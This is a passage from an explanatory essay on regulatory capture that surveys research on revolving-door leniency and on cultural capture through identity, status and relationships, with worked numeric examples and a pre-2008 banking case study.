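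More than one account can be true of the same official. An official might be strict with most companies but lenient with the one about to hire them. A study of officials' average strictness would not show this.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these firms are law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years, an examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

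Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision like this:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the amount of patent protection the examiner grants a firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms make up the protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves, and η is the part that may be connected with wanting to work there. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. η makes capture hard to detect, because an examiner who happens to receive excellent applications from a firm may approve more of them and also decide that it would be a good place to work, without favouring the firm.

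Examiners who later joined a firm had approved about 76 to 79 of every 100 applications from that firm, compared with about 67 of every 100 from other firms. The estimate of 76 compares how the same examiner treated different firms and allows for some firms filing better applications than others. Examiners couldn't pick easy cases from a favoured firm, because the office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit.

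Several further tests make an innocent explanation unlikely:

- Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them. In the most demanding comparison, they approved 5 percentage points more applications from other firms in their future employer's postcode area, against 8.5 points more from the employer itself.
- The favour to the future employer averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth but 7.4 points in weak years.
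- Examiners tended to take jobs near their old universities, and those who later left had approved more applications from firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. They had all chosen their universities before seeing any applications, so good applications could not have caused the preference.
- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

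These results fit leniency in return for a job much better than the other explanations. Loyalty from earlier work can't explain much, since most examiners come straight from university. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the examiner and the firm don't need to have an agreement. An examiner may just avoid annoying a possible future employer.

But examiners who later left were generally competent. Other things equal, the patents they granted received roughly 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except where a future or possible employer had filed the application. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into this difference, but it is what one would expect if examiners try to do good work and make exceptions for a few firms.

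### Enforcement lawyers and bank regulators

Studies of financial regulators have tended to find tougher enforcement by staff who later move to industry. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) examined whether SEC trial lawyers hold back in order to please future employers or work harder to show their skill. An early version, described in Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), covered 336 lawyers in civil lawsuits between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive. They referred more cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution or named more chief executives as defendants.

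The study included only cases that reached court. Michael Smallberg, an investigator who had also studied the SEC's revolving door, told The New York Times that he had found contacts between current and former staff long before that stage. If a lawyer persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation, there would be no lawsuit to measure. The study also mainly compared different lawyers, so it can't show whether an aggressive lawyer made an exception for one defendant. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive, which seems fair.

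*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tracked when people joined and left banking regulators, using more than 35,000 careers, according to PBS. More people both joined and left the agencies when enforcement was intense, though fewer left than joined. If banks rewarded leniency, one would instead expect more regulators to leave for banks when enforcement was lax. Lucca and colleagues take this pattern as evidence for "regulatory schooling", in which people work at an agency partly to learn rules that banks will pay them to understand.

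The data show where people worked but not how they treated any bank. A supervisor could have been lenient with a future employer and still left during a strict period, when a bank has more reason to reward leniency because others are being fined. The result is therefore evidence against a widespread exchange of leniency for jobs, but it doesn't rule out favours to particular banks.

Agencies seem to struggle to keep skilled people. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of those who began working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with only 64 per cent of those who began in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. An agency that keeps losing its best people will depend more on the industry for information, even if none of them ever gave anyone favourable treatment.

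Shive and Forster (2017) found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per financial firm rose by 24 per cent between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, market and balance-sheet measures of its risk fell significantly, and the firm did more to manage risk. The effect was strongest when the new executive came from an agency that monitored the safety of banks, such as the Federal Reserve.

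Shive and Forster found no such change when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or former regulators from agencies that didn't oversee them. This suggests that firms were hiring for relevant knowledge. But a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire a former regulator to help, in which case the new executive would not be the cause. Even if the hire did make the firm safer, the official may have favoured it while in office, since a company can reward a favour by hiring someone who is also good at the job.

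Other research finds that companies benefit both before and after a regulator joins them. According to Charles-Cadogan, a 2024 study by Katic and Kim found that companies got better regulatory outcomes mainly just before a regulator moved to them. That timing is consistent with regulators giving favourable treatment in return for jobs. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) mapped former officials' moves into companies. Charles-Cadogan reports that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing recent former regulators, and that some of these contracts became more expensive through renegotiation. The former regulators' personal connections or knowledge of government purchasing could explain the contracts.

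There is less evidence about people who move from industry into government. In a paper due to appear in *The Accounting Review*, Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied indirect ties of this kind among SEC staff who review companies' filings. They write in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that professional loyalties may last longer and reach further than the usual restrictions, which typically cover one or two years and mostly direct ties.

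Charles-Cadogan also cites a study of European bank supervision by Colonnello and colleagues. Where former financial executives sat on supervisory boards, banks held less regulatory capital and grew faster, at least before the euro area centralised its supervision. A government that wanted lighter supervision might have appointed more of these executives, so the study doesn't show that they caused the lower capital or faster growth.

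### Analysts who grade the risk of default

Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts do something close to defining a hazard when they judge how likely a borrower is to default. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They used ratings from other agencies as a benchmark to separate changes in a company's finances from changes in the analyst's generosity. Before switching jobs, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

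Elisabeth Kempf reached a more favourable conclusion from ratings of securitised debt, which is made up of bundled loans. *The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) found that the investment banks that sold these securities were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and that analysts became more accurate as their chances of such a job improved. An earlier version followed 245 analysts between 2000 and 2009. Those who eventually moved to investment banks were more accurate on average than others who rated similar securities at the same time, but not when they rated their future employers' securities.

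The two studies are compatible because an analyst's future employer usually accounts for a small part of the analyst's work, so accuracy elsewhere can raise the average even if the analyst flatters that one company. Kempf found that analysts' usual advantage over their colleagues disappeared when they rated their future employers' securities, but the results don't show that they rated those securities less accurately than their colleagues did. Kempf's 2017 version also found that optimistic ratings significantly improved an analyst's chances of a job only at banks whose securities the analyst had recently rated.

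An analyst who never leaves may also have reasons to be lenient. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to get promoted. Moody's earns its money from the companies it rates, so it would have had a reason to keep them happy even if the revolving door had been closed.

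### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers compared different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann, and Cornaggia and colleagues, could compare how the same person treated a future employer and other companies, which was not possible in the studies of SEC lawyers and bank regulators. An official who was lenient towards one company and diligent towards the rest would look captured in the first kind of study but ambitious in the second.

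The jobs also differ in how many people share a decision. A patent examiner decides more or less alone. A supervisor has to approve the decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and have incentives to maximise their unit's output. Someone who needs several colleagues to agree has less power to favour a company, and a company that wanted to reward leniency would have trouble telling who was responsible for it.

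The visibility of an official's work determines which kind of reputation the official can build. An SEC lawyer sues a chief executive in public, so law firms can see how well the lawyer performs. When a patent examiner approves a slightly overbroad claim, hardly anyone notices except the firm that filed the application. The examiner therefore takes little risk in approving such claims and would gain little by rejecting them.

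The third difference is whether the official knows who a future employer might be. The cover sheet of every letter between the patent office and a law firm names both the firm and the examiner, so each knows whom to please. An official who could end up at any of several hundred companies can more safely rely on general competence than on a favour to one of them.

The employer's interests matter too. A law firm that files patents loses when an examiner is strict with its clients. A firm that defends companies against the SEC may get more business when the SEC is aggressive, even though its clients would prefer to be left alone.

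### Definitions instead of single cases

An official who defines a hazard usually decides for a whole industry at once. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) provides the most relevant evidence, using payroll records for 22 million US federal employees. Federal staff whose basic salary reaches a certain level are barred from contacting their former agency on behalf of anyone else for a year after leaving, which makes them less useful to an employer. If officials care about later jobs, some should keep their salaries just below that level.

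In 35 agencies, significantly more staff than expected kept their salaries just below the threshold that triggers a post-employment restriction, partly by giving up promotions and accepting smaller raises. The SEC is a good check because its staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013 and clustered below the threshold only afterwards. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found that congressional staff behave similarly.

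The share of officials who do this is less certain. The July 2023 version estimates that 31 per cent of staff in the affected agencies responded and gave up 15 per cent of their potential pay. A summary from Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) three months earlier gave 32 and 5 per cent, and Charles-Cadogan cites a newer version with 49 and 7.4 per cent. The clustering is convincing evidence that many officials value outside jobs while still in government, but the exact figures are not reliable.

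Kalmenovitz and colleagues then compared agencies' rules and found that the agencies with clustering imposed a lighter burden. The burden should have been heavier if officials wanted to increase the value of their expertise. These agencies had 5.1 fewer rules in preparation, where the average agency had 7.2, and companies spent less time and money complying with their existing rules. The agencies with clustering also had more independence from elected politicians and oversaw better-paid industries. The researchers allowed for such differences but acknowledge that others could remain, so the association may not be causal. They also take no position on whether the lighter burden was bad for the public.

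SEC staff cluster below the threshold, which shows that they value outside jobs, but the SEC lawyers who left for defence law firms had been unusually aggressive. Wanting a job in the industry therefore doesn't determine whether an official will be soft or strict.

Whether an official who writes definitions can expect a job from industry probably depends most on how concentrated the industry is. Suppose a looser limit on a solvent would save 40 equal companies 80 million dollars in total. Each would gain 2 million, and each would prefer that another company hire the official. If one company had half the market, it would gain 40 million and have reason to offer the job itself. When a definition affects only two or three companies, it is nearly as good a favour as an individual decision, and the official knows which companies have reason to return it.

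Even in a larger industry, officials may soften a definition to avoid offending anyone who might hire them. Patent examiners were similarly lenient toward firms near their future employer. Officials are more likely to soften a measurement method or an exemption than the main text of a rule, which campaigners and journalists may read. They may also gain by making the definition complicated, because they will know which cases it leaves open, and every company it covers could use that knowledge, whether the definition is too strict or too lax.

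Banning officials from industry jobs would remove some of these incentives, but it could discourage skilled people from joining the regulator. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate from their model that abolishing the one-year restriction would increase leniency by 1.3 per cent and recruitment by only 0.1 per cent. These small estimates are a poor guide to the effects of a lifetime ban, which would limit recruits' later careers far more. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make an official's freedom to take a job depend on what the official reported about the company. This rule would be hard to apply to people who write definitions, because a definition affects many companies and may be written by several people.

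### Conditions for influence through careers

Staff movement is most likely to distort a hazard definition when:

- The people who write it expect to need another job, or want one that pays much better, and the affected companies are among the likely employers. For ties from earlier work, they only need to have come from the industry.
- They can identify those employers while they still have influence over the definition. A few large companies make this easy.
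- One person, or a small group, can change something that matters to the companies, and the companies can tell who was responsible.
- Leniency is hard for outsiders to see, or costs little when they do see it. If other employers can recognise good work and will pay for it, the same ambition may make officials stricter or more accurate.
- The company can deliver the reward. A restriction on later jobs weakens this condition if it lasts long enough and officials can't arrange to avoid it, but it does nothing about loyalties they already had when they arrived.

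## Shared identity, status and outlook: cognitive and cultural capture

An official who wants no favours or later job from an industry, and who has time to check every figure, may still come to see the industry's problems the way the industry does. That official could give a company what it wants and sincerely believe that the decision serves the public. Researchers call this cognitive or cultural capture. It is probably the hardest kind of influence to prove, because the officials affected are unaware of it and so can't admit to it.

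### From deep capture to cultural capture

Kwak traces the worry back at least to Alexis de Tocqueville, who blamed America's shortage of distinguished politicians on social pressure to agree with the majority. The legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon gave it a modern form in 2003, arguing that interests can capture people's "interior situation", roughly the beliefs and assumptions behind their behaviour. They called this deep capture. They were describing society as a whole, which makes the idea hard to apply to one agency, because an official may share a belief with most of the country without having learned it from the industry.

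In *Central banks and financial crises*, the economist Willem Buiter (2008) narrowed the idea to the people in charge of a state body and called it cognitive regulatory capture. He used it to explain why, in his view, the US Federal Reserve was too sensitive to Wall Street's fears. He meant that officials absorb, "as if by osmosis", the aims, interests and picture of reality of the group they are supposed to regulate. This can happen without anyone trying to influence them, so much of what Buiter describes would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

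In *13 Bankers* (2010), Simon Johnson and James Kwak suggested that officials might adopt such a view partly for the prestige it brings. They argued that the belief that unrestricted finance is always good for society had become "cultural capital" in this sense. A year later Lawrence Baxter applied the idea of deep capture to financial regulation. He thought that the most powerful participants shared so much background, education and experience that officials might not even perceive a different view. In a body that defines hazards, this could mean that nobody ever proposes listing a particular danger.

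Kwak's later chapter describes how this could happen through shared identity, status and personal relationships. He calls the influence cultural because it works through shared, unstated understandings, and capture because the decisions can be the same as if the industry had bought them.

### Bribes, arguments and convictions

Suppose an official has to limit the solvent vapour in factory air. The manufacturer proposes 30 units, campaigners propose 10, and the official chooses 30. If the manufacturer paid for the decision, the official knows it and would presumably have chosen 10 for a larger payment. If the manufacturer's evidence was convincing, the official would have accepted it from anyone and would drop it if someone found a mistake. If the official has thought since university that chemical limits are too strict, the manufacturer may have had no effect on the decision.

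In cultural capture, officials judge information partly by who presents it. For example, an official accepts a manufacturer's data because its chemist seems like a sensible colleague, but would ask harder questions if a campaigner presented the same data. Kwak thinks such choices are "sticky" because neither a better offer nor a good argument easily changes them. An official's sympathy is less reliable for a company than a bribe, but it may last longer.

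Officials rarely fit only one of these descriptions. Kwak accepts that respectable economic arguments supported financial deregulation, and that presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed people who already believed in it. He claims only that social pressure made this plausible belief easier to adopt and harder to give up.

An official's sincere belief in the industry's case may still result from an ordinary career incentive. An official who sides with banks while believing that they harm their customers will feel some discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Coming to believe that free markets help those customers removes the discomfort. Kwak uses cognitive dissonance to explain how officials can serve their own careers without realizing it.

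The order of events can help separate these explanations. In 2000 and 2001, electricity sellers exploited the rules of California's new wholesale market. Rilinger, who studied the case, found that the regulators had misunderstood the market before the sellers exploited it, so the sellers' conduct in the market couldn't have caused the mistake, although they profited from it. An investigator who looked only at what the regulators believed during the crisis could easily have concluded that the sellers had captured them.

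### Identity

Researchers often study the effects of group membership by sorting people into groups at random or by some trivial preference, then watching how they treat one another. In one such experiment, Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li found that participants gave more money to members of their own group. Participants were also more likely to reward fellow members and less likely to punish them, which matters for regulators who impose fines. In another experiment, people trusted members of their own group more and were more trustworthy towards them.

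The trust result also appeared outside artificial laboratory groups, on an officers' course in the Swiss army. Trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. The army had assigned them to platoons at random, so they hadn't chosen to join people they already liked.

Identity may also affect how people think they ought to behave. In a model by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, the satisfaction people gain from belonging to a group depends on its status, how closely they resemble its ideal member and how well their actions fit what they expect of its members. Most people belong to several groups, and small cues can affect which one matters. Asian-American women scored differently on a maths test depending on whether researchers had first discreetly reminded them of their ethnicity or their sex.

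A regulator can identify with one side of a dispute or with a particular idea of the job. Kwak gives the example of a dispute over whether banks should have to obey each state's limits on credit card late fees. Two officials may both want customers to be better off but respond differently to the argument that free pricing lowers the overall cost of credit. One who feels like a steward of efficient markets will be open to it, while one who feels like a defender of ordinary people against large companies will be more suspicious.

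Kwak tells a story about the team setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new US agency, which visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept staff in the building. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the regulator's employee identified with the bank, which lobbyists would struggle to bring about.

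The revolving door makes this sort of identification easier, even for officials who don't want to leave. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Officials who stay may then meet lobbyists who recently did similar work, perhaps in the same office.

Shared identity doesn't always benefit companies. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Cynthia Farina point out that people who apply for jobs at an environmental agency probably have strong views about protecting the environment. Kwak thinks this helps explain why people often cite the Environmental Protection Agency as one that industry has not captured. The same loyalty could lead officials to ban something harmless because they trusted a weak study by a campaigner on their side. Other scholars doubt that ideology matters so much and think agency staff care more about promotion, good work and professional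 ethics.

### Status

Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave some participants in an experiment the status of "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, but chose them more or less at random. In a game where one person then proposed how to split some money and another could accept or reject the offer, people offered more to stars. They might have thought that someone who was good at trivia deserved more, but in later experiments high-status players did better in a market even when everyone could see that status was random.

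People also copy those they look up to. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended to follow high-status participants who gave to charity first, and that high-status participants were less likely to follow low-status ones. The admired skill need not be relevant. Kwak cites a society in which the best turtle hunters got more of a hearing on public affairs than other people did.

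Financiers had several kinds of status in the years before 2008. They were rich, and regulators in New York and Washington could see their wealth. Films and novels had made their work glamorous. At one point financial firms were hiring 40 per cent of the Princeton graduates who went straight into work. Well-known economists, some with Nobel prizes, supported the theories behind the firms' products and risk models.

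An official who couldn't follow the mathematics of a risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new method that famous economists supported. Deferring to the economists could be reasonable, because expert endorsement can be a fair sign that a theory is right. Deference becomes a problem when the question falls outside the experts' field. A chemist with a Nobel prize may understand how a solvent reacts without knowing how often factory fans break down.

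Kwak adds that agreeing with admired people can make officials feel admirable too. An official who adopts the latest theory feels part of a sophisticated group, and would lose that feeling by insisting on a cruder rule. Bodies that define hazards seem vulnerable to this, because a crude limit is sometimes safer but rarely earns admiration.

### Relationships

People behave differently towards those who can watch them and whom they will meet again. In one experiment, participants cooperated less when their partners couldn't see what they had done. The researcher kept reshuffling the pairs, often anonymously, so participants probably cared more about what others thought of them than about any later reward. Similarly, Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues who stood behind her and could see her work, but not if their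 shifts rarely overlapped with hers.

US Treasury officials invited a group of bloggers to a meeting in 2009. Steve Randy Waldman, a financial blogger who attended, came away flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to the officials, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". According to Kwak, who attended a similar meeting, the only material benefit was cookies. Here the government influenced its critics, but a company can influence a visiting official in the same way.

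Friendly relations with officials do harm mainly when some sides have them and others don't. Companies can afford to keep meeting officials. Early in 2011 the head of the US agency that regulates derivatives said it had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 per cent of them with larger institutions or corporations. A coalition of hundreds of campaign groups had taken part in the public debate over the new financial law, but couldn't match the companies once the work moved to the agencies.

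Some inspectors knew the people they inspect before they took the job. An employee at a Minerals Management Service office in Louisiana told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with the people there all their lives. Such an inspector can find it painful to shut down a platform even without wanting a job with an oil company.

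### Why complexity gives these influences more room

Regulators who can settle a question on their own have little reason to care who else holds an opinion on it. When the evidence is hard to judge, they rely more on their trust in the people presenting it. A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect.

Suppose an official's own estimate of a safe limit is 20 units, while the company's chemist recommends 30 and a campaigner recommends 10. The two outsiders are equally reliable, but the official gives the chemist three times as much weight because they trained together. If w is the weight the official gives to the estimate of 20, the limit is

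(20w + 3 × 30 + 1 × 10) / (w + 4)

If the official trusted both outsiders equally, the limit would be 20 units whatever the value of w. With the official's misplaced trust, the limit for a familiar substance, where w might be 16, is 420/20 = 21 units. For a new and complicated substance, where w might be only 1, it is 120/5 = 24 units. The same misplaced trust raises the limit four times as much when the official knows less.

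The official in this example had a rival source that was just as good, unlike the uninformed agency in McCarty's model. Independent experts would help with either problem, but an expert who admires the same chemist would help less.

### Surveys and experiments with supervisors

None of the experiments behind Kwak's three routes involved a regulator. The most direct evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the central bank supervises the soundness of financial firms and a separate authority supervises their conduct. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone responsible for supervision at both institutions and analysed 254 responses.

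Veltrop and de Haan asked supervisors to rate statements from 1 to 7, including some about identifying with the financial sector, such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". They also asked how strongly the supervisors identified with being a supervisor, how long they had worked in the sector and how well they did their job. To discourage boasting, they asked supervisors to rate their performance as their boss would.

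The supervisors had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial sector. Those with more years there identified with it more strongly. The standardised coefficient was 0.18, so an extra 6.4 years (one standard deviation) went with identification that was 0.18 standard deviations stronger. Stronger identification went with lower performance (coefficient −0.17).

The second result depends on a statistical adjustment. Without it, the correlation between identifying with the sector and performance was only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their own profession (a correlation of 0.40), and those who identified with their profession reported better performance (0.22). Adjusting for professional identity alone gives roughly

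(−0.05 − 0.22 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ −0.16

which is close to the published coefficient. The adjustment is reasonable, because professional pride could hide the harm from sympathy with banks. But it means that supervisors who felt close to the sector were not noticeably worse at their jobs overall. They did worse only in comparison with colleagues who had equally strong professional identities.

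Professional identity also changed how much harm the sympathy seemed to do. If P is a supervisor's professional identification, in standard deviations above or below the average, the estimated effect of identifying with the sector is

−0.20 + 0.17P

The effect is −0.37 for a supervisor one standard deviation below the average and −0.03, practically nothing, for one the same distance above it. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend training and professional associations that encourage supervisors to take pride in being supervisors.

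The harm from past employment looks small. Multiplying 0.18 by −0.17 gives about −0.03, so by this route an extra 6.4 years in the sector went with a drop in performance of 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale.

The measure of performance is a bigger weakness. A supervisor who "adequately completes assigned duties" could still be too lenient, and if the boss was also sympathetic to banks, leniency might earn a good rating. The ratings also correlated at only 0.17 with the formal annual evaluations that some supervisors reported. The survey gives good evidence that people bring an attachment to the industry with them, but weaker evidence that this attachment affects their work.

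Veltrop and de Haan also doubt that rotating staff would help, because they say that time at the agency didn't affect identification with the sector. But in their own regression, longer-serving supervisors identified with the sector slightly more, with a statistically significant coefficient of 0.14. This gives some support to rotation, although a survey at one moment can't show that the years of contact caused the difference, since people who disliked the sector may have left.

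A later study led by Veltrop examined leniency itself, using an experiment and a survey at two Dutch supervisory agencies. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Past experience in the sector increased leniency through this identification, and the link was weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity. These findings fit the earlier results but do not rely on self-rated performance.

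Researchers have found a similar pattern in private firms that are paid to check whether other companies obey regulations. *Mitigating Ingroup Bias in Regulatory Firms*, a study reported by Carnegie Mellon University, found that inspectors at such firms favoured members of their own group, and that professionalism reduced the effect of this bias on how strictly they enforced the rules.

Professional pride may protect some hazard-defining bodies less than it protects bank supervisors. The Dutch survey asked about the profession of supervisor, which bankers don't share. A toxicologist at an agency belongs to the same profession as the toxicologists at a chemical company, and may have studied with them and read the same journals. Identifying strongly with that profession could encourage high standards, but it could also make the company's experts seem like allies against laypeople.

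### Shaping what officials want

Surveys can measure an official's sympathies, but researchers have to observe policymakers to learn how an industry's view became the normal one. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, did this in an ethnographic study of digital trade provisions, the parts of international trade agreements that deal with matters such as moving data between countries.

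The title refers to three ways of using power that political theorists distinguish: winning an open dispute, keeping a subject off the agenda, and shaping what others want so that they see nothing to dispute. The industries Stigler describes mostly use the first. Li argues that capture can also work through culture, and combines capture theory with cultural sociology to explain how it begins and persists.

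If trade officials learn to call any restriction on moving data a barrier to trade, a technology company doesn't need to argue against a particular privacy law, because the officials already class it as something they should remove. A body that defines hazards also works with categories, and whoever supplies them may have more influence than someone who later argues about a threshold. An ethnographer can watch officials learn to use such a category, but can't tell from a single case what they would have decided without it.

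### Whether anyone can test the theory

The obvious objection to cultural capture is that it can explain any decision, since officials who side with a company can be said to identify with the industry, and strict officials with their profession or with campaigners. Kwak concedes much of this. He writes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined the outcome, because people always have several possible reasons for their beliefs. Laboratory experiments can separate those reasons, but he thinks this is unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy.

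He replies that ignoring the influence on those grounds would be a mistake, since a government that guarded only against bribery would leave every other route open. That is a sensible reason for precautions, but it doesn't show that cultural capture has occurred in any given agency. Showing that still requires evidence that officials would have decided differently without the social pressure.

Kwak may be too pessimistic about getting such evidence. An agency could ask its staff to assess the same toxicology study, telling half that it came from a manufacturer and half that it came from a campaign group. If the two groups reached different conclusions, the evidence alone couldn't explain the difference. Some caution about the source would be rational, so the agency would also need to know how reliable each kind of source had been. *Ingroup Bias in Regulatory Enforcement and Implications for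 Food Integrity*, a registered plan for an experiment on food standards inspectors, includes a related test of whether inspectors adjust their monitoring differently after catching a producer from their own group than after catching one from another group.

Case studies can also count against the theory. Heims and Moxon found elements of cultural capture in the American decisions on the painkiller Vioxx, along with traces of the revolving door and information overload. None of these amounted to strong capture, so regulators can sympathize with an industry without that sympathy deciding the outcome.

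Another difficulty is that people have always had friends, admired the successful and trusted their own group, so these tendencies can't by themselves explain why regulation changed at a particular time. Kwak answers that circumstances made them more powerful in finance. New products raised questions that existing law didn't settle, growing complexity made them harder to judge, the industry spent more on lobbying, and bankers' pay rose far above officials'. This explanation makes the theory easier to test, because it implies that cultural influence should be weak in simple, poorly paid and unglamorous industries. Nobody seems to have made that comparison systematically.

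### Ways to weaken the influence

Officials need information from companies, so agencies can't avoid the problem by keeping the two apart. Kwak suggests including other people in these discussions, for example by appointing a public advocate for consumers or giving campaign groups full access to the process. He also suggests recruiting from more varied backgrounds and having outsiders review an agency's analysis, though outsiders who admire the same people as the agency does would add little.

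An agency could also employ a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. Researchers asked people playing the two sides in a lawsuit to list the weaknesses in their own case, which eliminated their bias in their own favour and made settlement easier. But those people had to do this only once, whereas an agency's devil's advocate would have to keep disagreeing with the same colleagues for years and would feel the same pressure as everyone else to get along with them.

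### Conditions for influence through identity and outlook

Shared identity, status or relationships are most likely to distort a hazard definition when:

- The evidence leaves several defensible answers, and the people who choose between them can't easily check the claims for themselves.
- They share a background or profession with one of the affected groups, admire it or meet its members often. An AI system that helped to define hazards wouldn't need to meet anyone, since it could acquire an outlook from its training.
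- Groups with opposing interests have less contact with them or less prestige in their eyes. If the opposing groups have more of both, the distortion will probably run the other way.
- They have no strong identity of their own that separates them from the people they regulate, and few colleagues who see the matter differently.
- The favoured group's view can pass for a reasonable account of the public interest, so that officials can adopt it without feeling that they have changed sides.

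## Financial regulation before 2008 as a test of the theories

In the two decades before the financial crisis, the agencies that regulated American banks repeatedly relaxed their rules in ways the industry wanted. Banks lobbied heavily, knew more than their supervisors about their own products, hired former officials and enjoyed great prestige, so every theory of capture seems to apply. The period is a difficult test because all these mechanisms were present at once, so the outcome can't show which of them mattered, or whether any did.

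### What someone alleging capture has to prove

To prove capture, Carpenter and Moss require evidence for all three parts of their definition (the public interest, the shift in policy, and the industry's intent and action). The industry's action must also have been effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Anyone who can't show all of this should make a smaller claim.

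People often offer a motive in place of evidence that the industry acted. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbours heard a son quarrel with his father days before someone killed the father. The police might reasonably suspect the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll replied that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter, in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), adds that few studies have ruled out innocent explanations when an agency's decisions match an industry's wishes.

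In finance, the size of the crisis tempts people to treat the earlier policies as obviously wrong. Kwak warns that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad policy, because a sensible gamble can fail. Some invented figures show how much the crisis should count. Suppose a lighter rule makes credit cheaper by 50 billion dollars a year but brings some risk of a crisis that costs 2 trillion. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the public gains 50 − 20 = 30 billion a year on average. If it is 4 per cent, the public loses 80 − 50 = 30 billion. The chance of at least one crisis in 20 years is

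1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% in the first case, and 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56% in the second.

Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should therefore, after a crisis, put the odds that the rule was bad at about three to one. The crisis is evidence against the regulators' judgement, but there is still a fair chance that they were unlucky, and the crisis is not evidence about whether banks caused the decision.

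In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a measure of the public interest that doesn't depend on the cost of the crisis. He would compare what an agency did with the intent of the laws that Congress passed and the courts upheld. The comparison works best when the law is clear, and it assumes that the industry did not shape the law, which is a large assumption in banking.

People who lost an argument with an agency may be poor judges of whether an industry captured it. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, asked the interest groups involved in 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents whether they would call the process captured. She gave them a common definition, but groups that had worked on the same rule still disagreed. Those that had achieved less of what they wanted were more likely to allege capture.

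According to Wallach, the accusation is attractive because someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to show that its policy is bad, and can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of special interests. But the winners of a dispute also have a reason not to see capture. Yackee's finding therefore means that neither side's verdict is worth much without other evidence, but it doesn't show that the losers are wrong.

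### Late fees and state consumer laws

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she believed California law prohibited. Citibank ran its card business from South Dakota, and federal law let it charge customers in every state whatever interest South Dakota allowed. The case therefore depended on whether late fees counted as interest. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a regulation that classed them as interest.

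Twenty-five states and several consumer organisations supported Smiley, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC supported Citibank. In 1996 the Supreme Court deferred to the OCC and ruled for the bank, although it acknowledged that the litigation seemed to have prompted the regulation.

Policy moved towards the industry here, and the industry openly argued for the move. It is less clear whether policy also moved away from the public interest. The Court held only that the OCC's reading of the law was reasonable, not that it was correct, but even that makes it hard to argue that the OCC departed from what Congress intended. Kwak accepts as plausible the argument that freedom to set fees lowers the overall cost of credit, and adds that the OCC may simply have been interpreting the statute.

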